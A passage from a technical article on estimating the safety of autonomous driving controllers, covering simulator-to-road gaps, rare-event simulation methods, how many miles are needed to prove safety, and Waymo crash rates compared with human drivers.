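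| Wicker and colleagues | Lower bound on reaching a goal safely within a fixed time | BNN model of the motion, with new weights at every step | Four state variables and 50 hidden neurons for 50 steps |
| Lechner and colleagues | Safety of every run, without a time limit | Known motion without noise, and a controller that rejects some weights | Two or three state variables |
| PAC-Bayes control | Upper bound on expected cost, with a set miss probability | New environments from the training distribution | No fixed limit, but the KL term must stay small |
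| Semi-probabilistic verification | Safety guarantee that is partly statistical | Known motion and a learned image generator | Camera-based controllers |

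## When the road differs from the simulator

The intervals around the estimated safety probability all concern the simulator. Write $\eta_{\text{sim}}$ for the safety probability in simulation, $\eta_{\text{road}}$ for the one on a real road, and $\hat\eta$ for the estimate. The total error is

$$\hat\eta-\eta_{\text{road}}=(\hat\eta-\eta_{\text{sim}})+(\eta_{\text{sim}}-\eta_{\text{road}}).$$

More runs shrink only the first bracket. With a million runs, the simple bound gives a margin of 0.0014 at $\gamma=0.05$, but if the simulator is wrong by 0.04, the interval will almost certainly exclude the road's value. The wider interval from 738 runs might have contained it.

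The second bracket has three sources. The simulator may sample rain, darkness or heavy traffic in the wrong proportions. It may produce the wrong images or physics for a given situation. Simulated drivers and pedestrians may also react to the car differently from real ones.

### Rain in the wrong proportions

If a share $r$ of all drives takes place in rain, the overall safety probability is

$$\eta_1=(1-r)\,\eta_{\text{dry}}+r\,\eta_{\text{rain}}.$$

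For the dropout controller at the roundabout, Michelmore and colleagues report a safety probability of 0.87 without rain and 0.58 with rain included, but they don't report the share of rainy runs, $r$, or the safety probability in rain, $\eta_{\text{rain}}$. The figures are consistent with a third of the runs being rainy and none of those being safe, since $\tfrac23\times0.87=0.58$, but also with half the runs being rainy and 29% of those being safe. The table shows the result for other climates under each assumption.

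| Share of drives in rain | If no rainy run is safe | If 29% of rainy runs are safe |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.87 | 0.87 |
| 5% | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| 20% | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| 50% | 0.44 | 0.58 |

At 5% rain, the two assumptions give nearly the same result, about 0.83. The same controller in the same simulator could therefore legitimately score 0.58 or 0.83, depending on how often the tester simulates rain. The 0.87 figure also combines different conditions, clear noon and dimmer light.

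The proportions of wet and dry runs can also change which controller looks better. Suppose a third of each controller's runs were in rain. If that share dropped to 5%, variational inference would score at least 0.87 however its failures divide between wet and dry runs, so it would stay ahead of dropout's 0.83. HMC could score anywhere from 0.67 to 0.97, so it might move from well above dropout to well below it.

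A tester who knows the road's proportions can correct the estimate without new runs by giving each run the weight

$$\frac{\text{share of its condition on the road}}{\text{share of its condition in the simulation}}.$$

If one third of the simulated runs were rainy but the road has 5% rain, each rainy run counts 0.15 times and each dry run 1.425 times. This reweighting works well when the simulation included many runs in every condition. If only 1% of the runs were rainy and the road has 30% rain, each rainy run counts 30 times. A test of 738 runs then has about seven rainy ones, and one more failure among them lowers the safety estimate by 4 percentage points.

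Reweighting can't account for a condition that never occurred in the simulation, because there is no run to reweight and the formula divides by zero. If 5% of real drives take place in snow and no simulated run did, the safety probability in snow could be anything from 0 to 1. This alone makes the overall probability uncertain by 0.05, and more runs in other weather can't reduce that. The same problem arises when a combination of conditions is missing. If simulated rain falls only at noon, reweighting can correct how often it rains but can't supply any runs on rainy nights.

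### When each step is slightly wrong

Researchers call the difference between simulated and real behaviour the reality gap. *The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) describes two ways it can mislead testers. They gain false confidence when the simulator is easier than reality, and faults in the simulator create false alarms, so engineers spend time on failures that no real car would have.

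If the gap is small at every step, one can limit its effect on a whole drive. Let $P_{\text{sim}}(\cdot\mid x)$ and $P_{\text{road}}(\cdot\mid x)$ be the distributions of the next state when the same controller drives from state $x$. Their total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any one set of next states. If this distance is at most $\tau$ in every state, and both kinds of drive start from the same distribution, then

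$$|\eta_{\text{sim}}-\eta_{\text{road}}|\le T\tau.$$

To see why, imagine a simulated car and a real car that start in the same state. If two distributions are within $\tau$ of each other, we can pair their random outcomes so that they differ with probability at most $\tau$. The two cars therefore separate at any given step with probability at most $\tau$, and at some point in $T$ steps with probability at most $T\tau$. If they never separate, the two drives are either both safe or both unsafe. The argument requires the state to include everything that affects the next step, such as tyre grip and other drivers' intentions.

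With $\tau=0.001$, the bound is 0.06 over 60 steps, which is only six seconds of driving at ten steps a second. This is already more than the sampling margin of 0.05 in the Oxford tests. Under these assumptions, the estimate of 0.91 for variational inference would support a value of at least $0.91-0.05-0.06=0.80$ on the road, down from 0.86 with the sampling margin alone. Over a minute, the bound rises to 0.6, which makes it nearly useless.

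The true gap is often much smaller than the bound, because many differences are harmless or the controller corrects them. But the gap can also be about as large as the bound. If a real car's steering fails once in 1,000 steps, every failure causes a crash, and the simulated car's steering never fails, the real safety probability over 60 steps is $0.999^{60}\approx0.94$, while the simulated one is 1.

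### Why nobody can simply measure τ

Total variation distance is extremely sensitive to small shifts between distributions. Suppose a car's sideways position after one step follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1 cm, both on the road and in the simulator. To keep $\tau$ below 0.001, the centres of the two curves must be within about 0.025 mm of each other.

Camera images make this worse. If a program sorts an equal mix of real and simulated images, its accuracy can't exceed $(1+d)/2$, where $d$ is the total variation distance between the two kinds of image. An accuracy of 95% therefore proves that $d$ is at least 0.9. When $d$ is large, comparing images can't establish a small $\tau$. The simulator may still be good for testing, because the program might be relying on a detail that has no effect on the steering, such as the texture of the asphalt.

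Engineers could instead compare the resulting commands, but they would have to put a real car and a simulated car in the same state repeatedly, and measuring a single probability to within 0.001 takes about 1.8 million samples by the simple bound. The limit also has to hold in every state the car might reach, including those just before a crash, where engineers have the least real data.

Some researchers measure the gap between simulator and road as a distance instead of using total variation. A 1 mm offset then counts as 1 mm, whereas total variation can treat it as a complete mismatch. *Towards Certified Sim-to-Real Transfer via Stochastic Simulation-Gap Functions* (2026) derives a limit on the gap between the simulated and real average next states, and this limit depends on the current state and command. Each state variable has its own limit and its own probability of error, and the chance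 that any limit is wrong is at most the sum of these probabilities. But an average can hide a rare, large deviation, which is often what causes a crash.

Small distances can also grow. If each step adds a 1 mm gap between the simulated and real cars, and the car's motion multiplies any existing gap by 1.1, the cars are about 3 metres apart after 60 steps. If the controller instead shrinks the existing gap to 0.8 of its size at each step, the cars never get more than 5 mm apart. Controllers that choose among steering classes are harder to analyse this way because their commands can jump.

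The guarantee by Ma and colleagues for controllers that steer from images also relies on a distance, because they assume that every real image lies within $\epsilon$ of some image their generator can produce from the same state. They check all images within that distance, so the proof doesn't depend on how often each one occurs. But the assumption has to hold for every state and every possible environment.

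### Other road users who react

$\tau$ also includes errors in how the simulator models other people's behaviour, which can be far larger than errors in tyre grip. Suppose a controller brakes hard in front of a vehicle that is following 12 metres behind at 15 metres per second, and both can brake equally well. Each second the following driver takes to react reduces the final gap by 15 metres. If simulated drivers react in half a second, the vehicles stop 4.5 metres apart in every run, but if real drivers take a full second, the vehicles collide every time.

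Simulators that replay recorded traffic leave out such reactions. In *Sim2Val*, Luo, Yang and colleagues (2025) used scenes from nuPlan, a large driving dataset, to compare simulations in which everyone follows a fixed path with more computationally demanding ones in which road users react. At intersections, the correlation between the two was only about 0.43 for a measure of whether a collision was less than one second away. Replay was therefore a poor guide to close encounters in the reactive simulations, though the comparison doesn't show which kind of simulation is closer to real traffic.

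Real road users may also change their behaviour once they learn how the car behaves. If pedestrians learn that it always stops for them, more of them may step out in front of it. A simulator fitted to traffic recorded before the car arrived can't include this change.

### Small cars and their digital copies

In *Mind the Gap!*, Stocco, Pulfer and Tonella (2021) compared a 1:16-scale electric car on an 11-metre indoor track with a simulated copy of the car and track. They took three steering network designs, including DAVE-2, and trained one version of each on 30 simulated laps and another on 30 real laps. All six networks then completed 50 laps in the environment they were trained in without leaving the track.

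On these ordinary laps, the steering angles had nearly the same distribution in the simulator and on the physical car, but the car's positions on the track did not. Comparing only the steering angles would have made the simulator look more realistic than it was. Dropout uncertainty was generally higher on the physical car.

The team then altered the camera images during the drive with 19 kinds of corruption, such as noise, blur and fog, at five strengths each. The table shows how many of the 95 laps each network completed without leaving the track.

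| Network | Simulated car | Physical car |
|---|---|---|
| DAVE-2 | 38 | 29 |
| Chauffeur | 32 | 27 |
| Epoch | 18 | 23 |

Overall, 31% of the simulated laps and 28% of the real ones were safe, but results often differed under individual conditions. The outcome was equally severe in 58% of the 285 pairs, worse in reality in 27% and worse in simulation in 15%. When the team changed brightness, contrast or colour saturation, DAVE-2 completed seven of 15 laps in simulation but only one of 15 on the real track. Image patterns designed to mislead the networks instead did more damage in simulation in 16 of 36 cases and never did more damage in reality.

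Some of these mismatches may have causes other than the simulator. The networks in each pair had the same design but different training data. Each condition also had only one lap per environment, so ordinary variation between laps could explain part of the disagreement.

In *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco (2025) removed the first of these problems by using a single DAVE-2 network, trained on real images, in every environment. They also tested two intermediate setups. In one, the physical car drove while the network received simulated images. In the other, called mixed reality, the network received real images with simulated objects added. The table shows how many runs failed.

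| Scene | Simulation | Physical car, simulated images | Mixed reality | Reality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obstacles on straight road | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Obstacles on and just after a bend | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Unfamiliar room | 0 of 3 | Not tested | 3 of 3 | 3 of 3 |

The simulator's physics had clear errors, such as a turning radius that was 45% too small in left turns. But the simulated images were the main cause of the failures at the bend, since switching to real images prevented the failures and switching to the physical car didn't. The network had been trained on real images, so the simulated ones were unfamiliar. The Oxford controllers would face the reverse problem, because they learned from simulated images and would first receive real ones on the road.

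The samples are small. If simulation and reality had the same failure rate, a split as extreme as five against zero would occur by chance less than 1% of the time, but three against zero would occur 10% of the time. Suppose the observed rates are right anyway, and a tester chooses the bend and the unfamiliar room equally often. The safety probability is then 0.5 in both simulation and reality, although every drive has opposite outcomes in the two. If 90% of the drives involve the bend, the safety probability is 0.1 in simulation and 0.9 in reality. Agreement between averages is therefore weak evidence that a simulator will be right for a different mix of scenes.

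### Correcting many simulations with a few real drives

Several recent methods use real drives to measure the simulator's error and subtract it. The tester repeats $n$ real drives in simulation, under conditions as similar as possible, and adds $N$ drives that are only simulated. With $Y_i$ as the real outcome of drive $i$ and $f_i$ as the simulated one, the estimate is

$$\hat\mu=\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}f_j+\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i-f_i).$$

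Suppose that 95% of 10,000 simulated drives are safe. In 100 paired drives, 94 are safe in simulation and 88 in reality. The correction is 0.88 − 0.94 = −0.06, so the estimated probability of a safe real drive is 0.95 − 0.06 = 0.89. If the outcomes differ in eight of the 100 pairs, the variance of the correction is about 28% lower than that of the real outcomes alone, so the same precision takes roughly 28% fewer real drives. A badly biased simulator doesn't invalidate the estimate, but it reduces the number of real drives needed only if the simulated car fails on mostly the same drives as the real one.

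Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, tested this approach, known as prediction-powered inference, on a robot arm that picks up objects. Their intervals are valid for any number of trials, provided that scores have known limits and trials are independent draws from the same distribution. With 60 paired trials, 700 additional simulations and a correlation of 0.72, the width of the 90% interval fell from 0.187 to 0.16. By the team's comparison, this reduced the number of real trials needed by over 25%. In another task the correlation was about −0.05, and simulation didn't help.

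The independence assumption was only approximately true. The extra simulated objects came from a separate digital library, because no large collection of real objects with matching 3D models exists. If those objects are easier to pick up than the real ones, the estimate is too high, and the paired trials can't correct for that.

Luo and colleagues apply a related technique, control variates, to real driving. It scales the simulated results to cancel as much of the variance as possible. With unlimited simulations, this reduces the variance to $1-\rho^2$ times the original, where $\rho$ is the correlation between simulated and real results. The remaining variance is 19% of the original at a correlation of 0.9 and 75% at 0.5.

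Their interval can use either Chebyshev's inequality or a normal distribution, but both versions estimate the variance from the data. Badithela and colleagues note that this doesn't guarantee coverage for small samples, and in their tests coverage could fall as they added more simulations. Luo and colleagues also assume independent samples from the target distribution, though they acknowledge that companies tend to collect more data from interesting or dangerous situations.

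Both methods still require real drives when failures are rare. If 138 paired drives are all safe both in simulation and in reality, the exact 95% interval for the rate of disagreement between the two still extends to 2.6%. A million more simulations wouldn't lower that limit, because they contain no information about failures that occur only in the real car.

Tangri and Calliess (2026), in *Probably Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer with Lifetime Validity*, don't use simulated outcomes as evidence. They train a new policy in a simulator and then judge it from real drives by an older policy that is already known to be safe. Each step of a recorded drive contributes the ratio

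$$\frac{\text{probability of the recorded action under the new policy}}{\text{probability of that action under the old policy}},$$

and the product of these ratios is the weight of the drive up to that point. The method yields an upper limit on the new policy's expected cost, which the tester can check after every batch of drives. A poor simulator makes the test need more real data but doesn't affect the guarantee, which covers an unlimited series of new policies with one total probability of error.

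This kind of reweighting fails for the same reason as reweighting the weather. It requires the old policy to sometimes take every action the new one might take, and the weights to stay below a known limit. A ratio of 1.1 at each of 60 steps gives a weight of about 304. Cutting off large weights makes the new policy look safer than it is. The Oxford controllers couldn't serve as the old policy in their published form because they always give the same command for the same image, so they provide no data about other commands.

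### Simulators made from recordings and learned world models

A simulator can also generate its images from recordings of real drives. Neural reconstruction turns a recorded drive into a three-dimensional scene and produces new camera views when the simulated car leaves the original path. Luo and colleagues tested NVIDIA's internal version on 138 real drives through intersections, each paired with its reconstruction, and 781 further reconstructions. Simulated and real results for the closest distance to another vehicle had a correlation of 0.995. Combining the real and simulated results gave an interval as narrow as 807 real drives alone would have given.

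The agreement here is much stronger than it was for the small cars, but the test was also easier. The same driving policy produced the recordings and drove in the reconstructions, so the simulated car probably stayed near the original path, where the images are most accurate. A new controller that swerves or brakes earlier would rely more on views that no camera recorded. The study measured average distances, not collisions, and Luo and colleagues say that testing rare, dangerous outcomes needs separate work.

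The correlation can be much lower with other simulators. When the same team compared a four-legged robot with its simulation, the correlation was 0.07 and the simulations reduced the variance by less than 1%. A learned correction raised the correlation to 0.62, but training it used 50 of the 200 paired trials, so the variance fell by only 6% overall.

World models generate the whole future, usually as video, from the current scene and the controller's actions. They are quick to set up because they need no hand-built scenery. Badithela and colleagues describe using world models to test robot policies as still new, and warn that the models can hallucinate and that accurate physics remains a major challenge. A world model trained mostly on recordings of uneventful drives might show the car driving on smoothly where a real car would crash. Paired trials would be a fair test of such a model, because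 if its results correlated poorly with real ones, using it would do little or nothing to reduce the number of real drives needed.

### Ranking controllers and finding failures

Many researchers accept that simulated probabilities are wrong but still consider simulation useful. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a benchmark in CARLA, does not claim that its results carry over directly to real roads. It pairs each unfamiliar route with a familiar one at the same place and with the same traffic, so any drop in performance comes from the one thing that changed. Simulator errors that affect both routes equally cancel out.

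The same reasoning applies to rankings. If a simulator is too harsh on two controllers by the same amount, the better one still comes out ahead. Badithela and colleagues cite several studies in which simulated rankings of robot policies matched real ones. In the corruption tests by Stocco and colleagues, DAVE-2 came first, Chauffeur second and Epoch third in both environments, but the gap between first and last was 20 laps in simulation and six in reality.

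But errors aren't always equal in simulation and reality. At the bend with obstacles, Lambertenghi and colleagues also tested a modular system that detected obstacles with a depth sensor. In simulation, it failed in none of eight runs, while DAVE-2 failed every time. In reality, the modular system failed in four of eight runs and DAVE-2 in none of five, so the ranking reversed. When the team gave the modular system the exact obstacle positions, it had no failures in either environment, which suggests that its real-world failures came from perception errors that the simulated sensor didn't reproduce.

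Under the bound for small errors at each step, each estimate can be off by $\theta+T\tau$, so the ranking of two estimates is secure only if they differ by more than twice that. With $\theta=0.05$ and $T\tau=0.06$, the difference must exceed 0.22. The gap of 0.33 between variational inference and dropout at the roundabout would be large enough, but the gap of 0.14 between variational inference and HMC would not. Both comparisons also assume that the road has the same mix of weather as the test.

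A simulator doesn't have to be as accurate to find failures as it does to estimate how often they happen. A simulated crash gives engineers a specific situation to try on a test track, and if it is a false alarm, they have lost only the time and money spent on that test. Failures that don't appear in simulation are harder to find. Stocco and colleagues found that 25 of 86 cases that had gone well in simulation failed on the physical track.

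The researchers used dropout uncertainty to help decide which of these cases to try on the real car. They selected the 42 with simulated uncertainty above the median of all simulated drives, which included 21 of the 25 real failures. Skipping the other 44 would have saved about 13 hours of track time but missed four failures in which the car left the track and couldn't return.

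## From one short drive to millions of miles

Each safety probability from the Oxford tests covers one short manoeuvre, but a car on an ordinary trip has to get through many of them. If it passes $m$ roundabouts, each is safe with probability $p$, and the outcomes are independent, then all of them are safe with probability $p^m$. For the controller fitted by variational inference, ten roundabouts give

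$$0.91^{10}\approx0.39.$$

The uncertainty interval also widens, from 0.86–0.96 for one roundabout to 0.22–0.66 for ten. To give a commuter who passes 500 roundabouts a year a 90% chance of a year without a failure, a controller would need to fail at only about one roundabout in 4,700. A failure in the Oxford test meant crossing a boundary line, which does not necessarily cause a crash, so 0.39 is the chance of passing ten roundabouts without crossing a line, not the chance of avoiding an accident.

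### When the drives aren't independent

The 0.91 is an average over several kinds of weather, and the roundabouts on one trip usually share the same weather. Suppose the controller always succeeds in some conditions and always fails in the others, which occur 9% of the time. All ten roundabouts are then safe with probability 0.91. In general, if $p$ varies from day to day but stays the same within a day,

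$$\mathbb E[p^m]\ge(\mathbb E[p])^m,$$

so shared conditions make a trip without failures more likely than the simple product suggests. The expected number of failures is still 0.9 per ten roundabouts, but they come in clusters. In a large fleet, one storm could make thousands of cars fail on the same afternoon.

Independence can also fail in the other direction. The simulated runs all began about 10 metres from the roundabout's entrance, but a real car may reach the next roundabout close to the edge of its lane or with dirt on the camera. If the safety probability fell to 0.80 after the first roundabout, the probability of passing all ten safely would be $0.91\times0.80^9\approx0.12$. The result can be even worse on a fixed route. If a delivery van passes the same ten junctions every day, and the controller always fails at one of them and never at the others, the van never completes a safe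 round even though the average safety probability per junction is 0.9.

### Is 99.9% enough for millions of cars?

Lechner and colleagues restricted a Bayesian controller to weights that they could prove safe. They object to sampling because even a 99.9% safety guarantee is too low for millions of vehicles, but they don't say what period the 99.9% covers. A million cars that each make two drives a day would have 2,000 failures a day if it covers one drive, or 1,000 failures in total if it covers a car's whole working life.

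Human drivers in the US have about 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles, according to 2022 national figures cited by the driverless taxi company Waymo. An average ten-mile drive therefore has about a 99.997% chance of ending without a police-reported crash. A car that crashed on one ten-mile drive in 1,000 would crash about 30 times as often as human drivers.

Michelmore and colleagues propose using their safety probability to certify that a controller is safe with high probability and to find scenarios where it needs more training data. The objection mainly affects the first use. Several hundred runs are enough for the second, because failure rates of 9%, 23% and 42% are easy to tell apart, and the drop in dropout's score when the team added rain showed which data was missing. The test becomes less useful as controllers improve. If one controller fails once in a million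 runs and another once in two million, 738 runs will almost certainly show no failures for either.

### Thirty million runs without a failure

Suppose a tester wants to show with 95% confidence that at most one run in ten million fails. If the true failure probability is $q$, the chance of seeing no failure in $n$ runs is $(1-q)^n$, or about $e^{-qn}$. This has to be at most 0.05 when $q=10^{-7}$, so

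$$n\ge\frac{\ln20}{10^{-7}}\approx3.0\times10^7.$$

Thirty million one-minute runs amount to 57 years of driving. A thousand simulators running in real time would finish in about three weeks.

Estimating the failure probability to within one in ten million in either direction is far harder with the simple bound, which asks for

$$n>\frac{\ln40}{2\times(10^{-7})^2}\approx1.8\times10^{14}$$

runs, or about 350 million years of driving. The number is so large because it grows with the square of $1/\theta$. The failure-free test needs far fewer runs, but it makes only a one-sided claim and works only if no run fails.

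Good controllers will often fail this test. One that fails once in 20 million runs is twice as safe as required, but it has only a 22% chance of completing 30 million runs without a failure. Even a controller ten times as safe as required passes only 74% of the time. A tester can instead plan about 47 million runs and allow one failure, if they decide this before starting.

One failure in ten million runs is a modest target for a real car. At 30 mph, a one-minute run covers half a mile, so the target amounts to 0.2 failures per million miles. Waymo estimates that human drivers on comparable streets have 0.21 crashes per million miles that cause serious injury or death. If every failure caused a serious injury, a controller that just met the target would be about as safe as those drivers.

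### Kalra and Paddock's 275 million miles

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organization RAND, applied the same calculation to deaths on real roads. They asked how far driverless cars would have to drive without a fatality to show, with 95% confidence, that their death rate was no higher than that of human drivers. *The Problem with Test Driving Autonomous Vehicles*, an article about the report, gives the human rate they used as 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. The answer was

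$$\frac{\ln20}{1.09\times10^{-8}}\approx275\text{ million miles}.$$

The US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has published newer rates. Its *Early Estimate of Motor Vehicle Traffic Fatalities and Fatality Rate in 2025* (2026) covers all of 2025, and Fox 32 Chicago's *Illinois traffic deaths drop 20% in first half of 2026* (2026) reports the agency's national figure for the first half of 2026.

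| Period | Deaths per 100 million miles | Miles needed without a death |
|---|---|---|
| Used in 2016 | 1.09 | 275 million |
| 2025, early estimate | 1.10 | 272 million |
| First half of 2026, early estimate | 1.02 | 294 million |

The full-year figure of 272 million is better because the death rate tends to be lower in the first half of the year. In 2025 it was 1.05 in each of the first two quarters and 1.15 in each of the last two.

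A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph day and night would need more than 12 years to drive 272 million miles. If one death occurred, the requirement would rise to 431 million miles. Estimating the death rate itself to within about 20% would require roughly 96 deaths, which would take 8.7 billion miles at the human rate. Kalra and Paddock give requirements from hundreds of millions to hundreds of billions of miles and conclude that test driving alone can't provide enough evidence about deaths and injuries before cars go on sale.

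Showing a lower rate of less serious crashes takes much less driving because these crashes happen more often. Waymo's benchmark for human drivers is 1.61 airbag-deployment crashes per million miles, so fewer than two million miles without such a crash would be enough to show a lower rate. Using this as evidence about deaths requires assuming that a car that avoids less serious crashes also avoids fatal ones.

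### Making dangerous situations more common

Simulation has an advantage over test driving here, because the tester can make dangerous situations more common and correct for this afterwards. This technique, called importance sampling, uses the same weights that correct a test with too much or too little rain, except that the tester skews the proportions on purpose.

Suppose a pedestrian steps out close in front of the car on one drive in 10,000, and the car then hits the pedestrian 10% of the time. If there are no other crashes, the crash probability is one in 100,000. In 10,000 ordinary runs, there is a 90% chance of seeing no crash at all. Importance sampling works as follows:

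1. Change the simulator so that a pedestrian steps out in half the runs.
2. Simulate 10,000 runs. About 5,000 will contain the pedestrian, and about 500 of those will end in a crash.
3. Give each crash a weight equal to the real probability of the situation divided by its probability in the test, which is $0.0001/0.5=0.0002$.
4. Add up the weights of the crashes and divide by the number of runs:

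$$\frac{500\times0.0002}{10{,}000}=0.00001.$$

The standard error of this estimate is about 4% of its value. Ordinary simulation would need 53 million runs for the same precision, so importance sampling is about 5,000 times faster in this example.

Now suppose the car also crashes in 40% of drives with strong glare, and glare occurs on one drive in 20,000. This adds two crashes per 100,000 drives, which triples the true crash probability. If the tester doesn't know about this and leaves glare at its natural frequency, the 10,000 runs have about a 90% chance of including no glare crashes in drives without a pedestrian. The estimate then stays near one in 100,000, and its standard error still appears to be 4%. If such a crash does occur, its weight is about 2, and it alone raises the estimate to seven times the true value. The method is right on average when the simulator can produce glare,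 but most individual tests make the car look three times as safe as it is, and every test does if the simulator never produces glare.

Testers usually don't know in advance which situations are dangerous. Adaptive methods begin with ordinary runs, select those that came closest to a crash, make similar situations more common and repeat. But they can concentrate on the first kind of crash they find. Low weights on the crashes and a small standard error are not evidence that the search has found all the important kinds, so some runs should continue to sample other conditions.

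### Splitting a crash into stages

Splitting doesn't change how often situations occur. It divides the way to a crash into stages and makes many copies of the runs that reach each stage. For a collision with another vehicle, the stages could be coming within 10 metres, coming within 3 metres, and contact:

1. Simulate 1,000 runs from the start. Suppose 100 come within 10 metres of another vehicle. Save the state of the simulator at that moment in each of them.
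2. Continue from each saved state ten times, with new random traffic and sensor noise. Suppose 50 of these 1,000 continuations come within 3 metres. Save their states too.
3. Continue from each of these 50 states 20 times. Suppose 20 of the 1,000 continuations end in a collision.

The estimate is the product of the three shares:

$$\frac{100}{1{,}000}\times\frac{50}{1{,}000}\times\frac{20}{1{,}000}=0.0001.$$

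A set of 3,000 ordinary runs would have only about a 25% chance of including at least one crash. If the continuations were independent, the standard error would be about 28% of the estimate, and ordinary simulation would need 130,000 runs to match that precision. The real error is larger because continuations from the same state resemble one another.

Splitting can miss a type of crash when the distance to other vehicles is a poor guide to danger. In normal traffic, many cars come within 10 metres of another vehicle. Suppose one in 1,000 of the runs that get this close does so because the network has failed to see a truck, and all such runs end in a crash. These crashes double the total crash probability, but there is a 90% chance that none of the 100 saved states comes from such a run, in which case copying them cannot produce one.

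### From a highway simulation to a test track

*Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly et al., 2018) used adaptive importance sampling, which was 2 to 20 times faster than ordinary simulation on a simulated highway. *Efficient Black-box Assessment of Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Norden, O'Kelly and Sinha, 2019) applied such methods to OpenPilot, a commercial driving system from Comma AI. The 2019 method needs no access to the system's internals, so it could test a Bayesian controller without changes to the network.

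Shuo Feng and colleagues report a much larger gain in *Dense Reinforcement Learning for Safety Validation of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), where testing became 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. They trained the surrounding vehicles to choose dangerous manoeuvres, using only the safety-critical moments in the driving data. They also tested a real car on a track while a computer simulated traffic around it.

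The gain depends on how rare the crashes are, so these figures don't show which method is best. In the pedestrian example, if the pedestrian stepped out ten times less often, importance sampling would be about 50,000 times faster than ordinary simulation instead of 5,000. All three studies also need a model of how often ordinary drivers make each manoeuvre. If that model is wrong, the weights are wrong too, and faster sampling doesn't correct the resulting error.

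*Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), which shares several authors with the 2023 work, tested Autoware.Universe, a complete open-source driving system, in simulation and on the University of Michigan's test track. The system had six of the 14 driving skills tested and crashed about 3.01 times per 1,000 miles, which is roughly 1,000 times the rate of an average human driver by the paper's estimate. At that rate, ordinary simulation would produce 100 crashes in about 33,000 miles, so the crash estimate hardly needs rare-event methods. The tests also revealed previously unknown unsafe scenarios, which are probably more useful to the system's developers than the exact crash rate.

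### What driverless taxis have shown on real roads

By June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly the distance that Kalra and Paddock's calculation gives for the 2025 death rate. That calculation requires that no deaths occur, but Waymo's summary counts deaths and serious injuries together. Its figures imply about three crashes with a death or serious injury, compared with 58 expected from human drivers over the same distance.

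The table compares Waymo's crash rates per million miles with its human benchmarks. The intervals are based on the number of Waymo crashes (about 3, 183 and 80), with the benchmarks treated as exact.

| Outcome | Waymo | Human benchmark | Reduction | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 0.01 | 0.21 | 95% | 85% to 99% |
| Any injury | 0.67 | 3.77 | 82% | 79% to 85% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 0.29 | 1.61 | 82% | 77% to 85% |

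The reduction varies with the type of crash. Waymo had 15 injury crashes with other vehicles at intersections, compared with the 404 its benchmark predicts. It had 88 rear-end injury crashes, compared with a predicted 169. Rear-end crashes make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The counts include crashes that were the other driver's fault.

The methods come from peer-reviewed papers, but Waymo updates the figures itself. The most recent peer-reviewed comparison it lists, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025), covers 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo's Safety Stats Are So Good*, it found 85% fewer suspected serious injuries, 92% fewer pedestrian crashes and 96% fewer intersection crashes than the human benchmarks.

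Outside researchers have also found lower crash rates, though the reductions are not always as large. *Rise of the machines* (Teoh and colleagues, 2026), a study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), compared Waymo with human drivers on crashes serious enough to report to the police. Waymo had 64 such crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) gives the rates as 1.28 per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers. With the human rate treated as exact, 64 crashes give a 95% interval of 60% to 76% for the reduction.

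The results differed widely between cities. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports a crash rate lower than that of human drivers by 76% in Phoenix, 71% in Los Angeles and 35% in San Francisco, but 4% higher in Austin, where the sample was small. An average over the four cities would therefore be a poor forecast for a fifth city.

Insurance claims offer a comparison that doesn't depend on police reports. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) summarizes a study of 25.3 million Waymo miles, which found 88% fewer property damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall. The reductions were 86% and 90% compared with human drivers in the newest cars, which have modern driver assistance.

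### How much depends on the benchmark

Waymo has to report even minor contact, but many human drivers don't report their crashes, so Waymo assumes that 32% of human drivers' injury crashes never reach police records and raises the benchmark accordingly. Without this correction, the benchmark for injury crashes would be about 2.56 per million miles instead of 3.77, and the reduction would be 74% instead of 82%. The benchmarks for airbag deployments and serious injuries aren't corrected, so if some of those crashes also go unreported, Waymo's advantage is larger than the table shows.

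The choice of streets matters even more. Waymo adjusts each city's benchmark to the areas where its cars drive most, and the adjusted benchmark for injury crashes ranges from 1.95 in Phoenix to 6.71 in San Francisco. Waymo's San Francisco rate is 90% below the local benchmark but only 66% below Phoenix's. The adjustment is reasonable because dense areas have more crashes, but mileage data are too coarse to also adjust for the time of day.

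The benchmark also includes drunk and distracted drivers, so it compares Waymo with current traffic, which is a lower standard than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo says researchers lack the mileage data to calculate crash rates for sober, attentive drivers. The comparison also leaves out crashes in which nothing touched the Waymo car, even if its behaviour contributed, because police data don't count untouched vehicles either. For example, it excludes a collision between two cars behind a Waymo that brakes suddenly.

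The human benchmarks exclude freeways, and the cities where Waymo operates have little snow. Like a simulation without snow, Waymo's real miles therefore provide little evidence about driving in snow.

### Empty cars and other operators

A human-driven car always has at least one person inside who could get hurt, but a driverless taxi is often empty. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) examines crash reports that operators of automated driving systems must file with NHTSA. About 52% of the driverless crashes involved a car without passengers. Among the more severe crashes, someone was injured in 28% of the driverless cases and 66% of the human-driven ones. When Jang counted only driverless cars with passengers, the driverless injury rate rose to 44%, so empty cars accounted for about 42% of the gap between the two rates.

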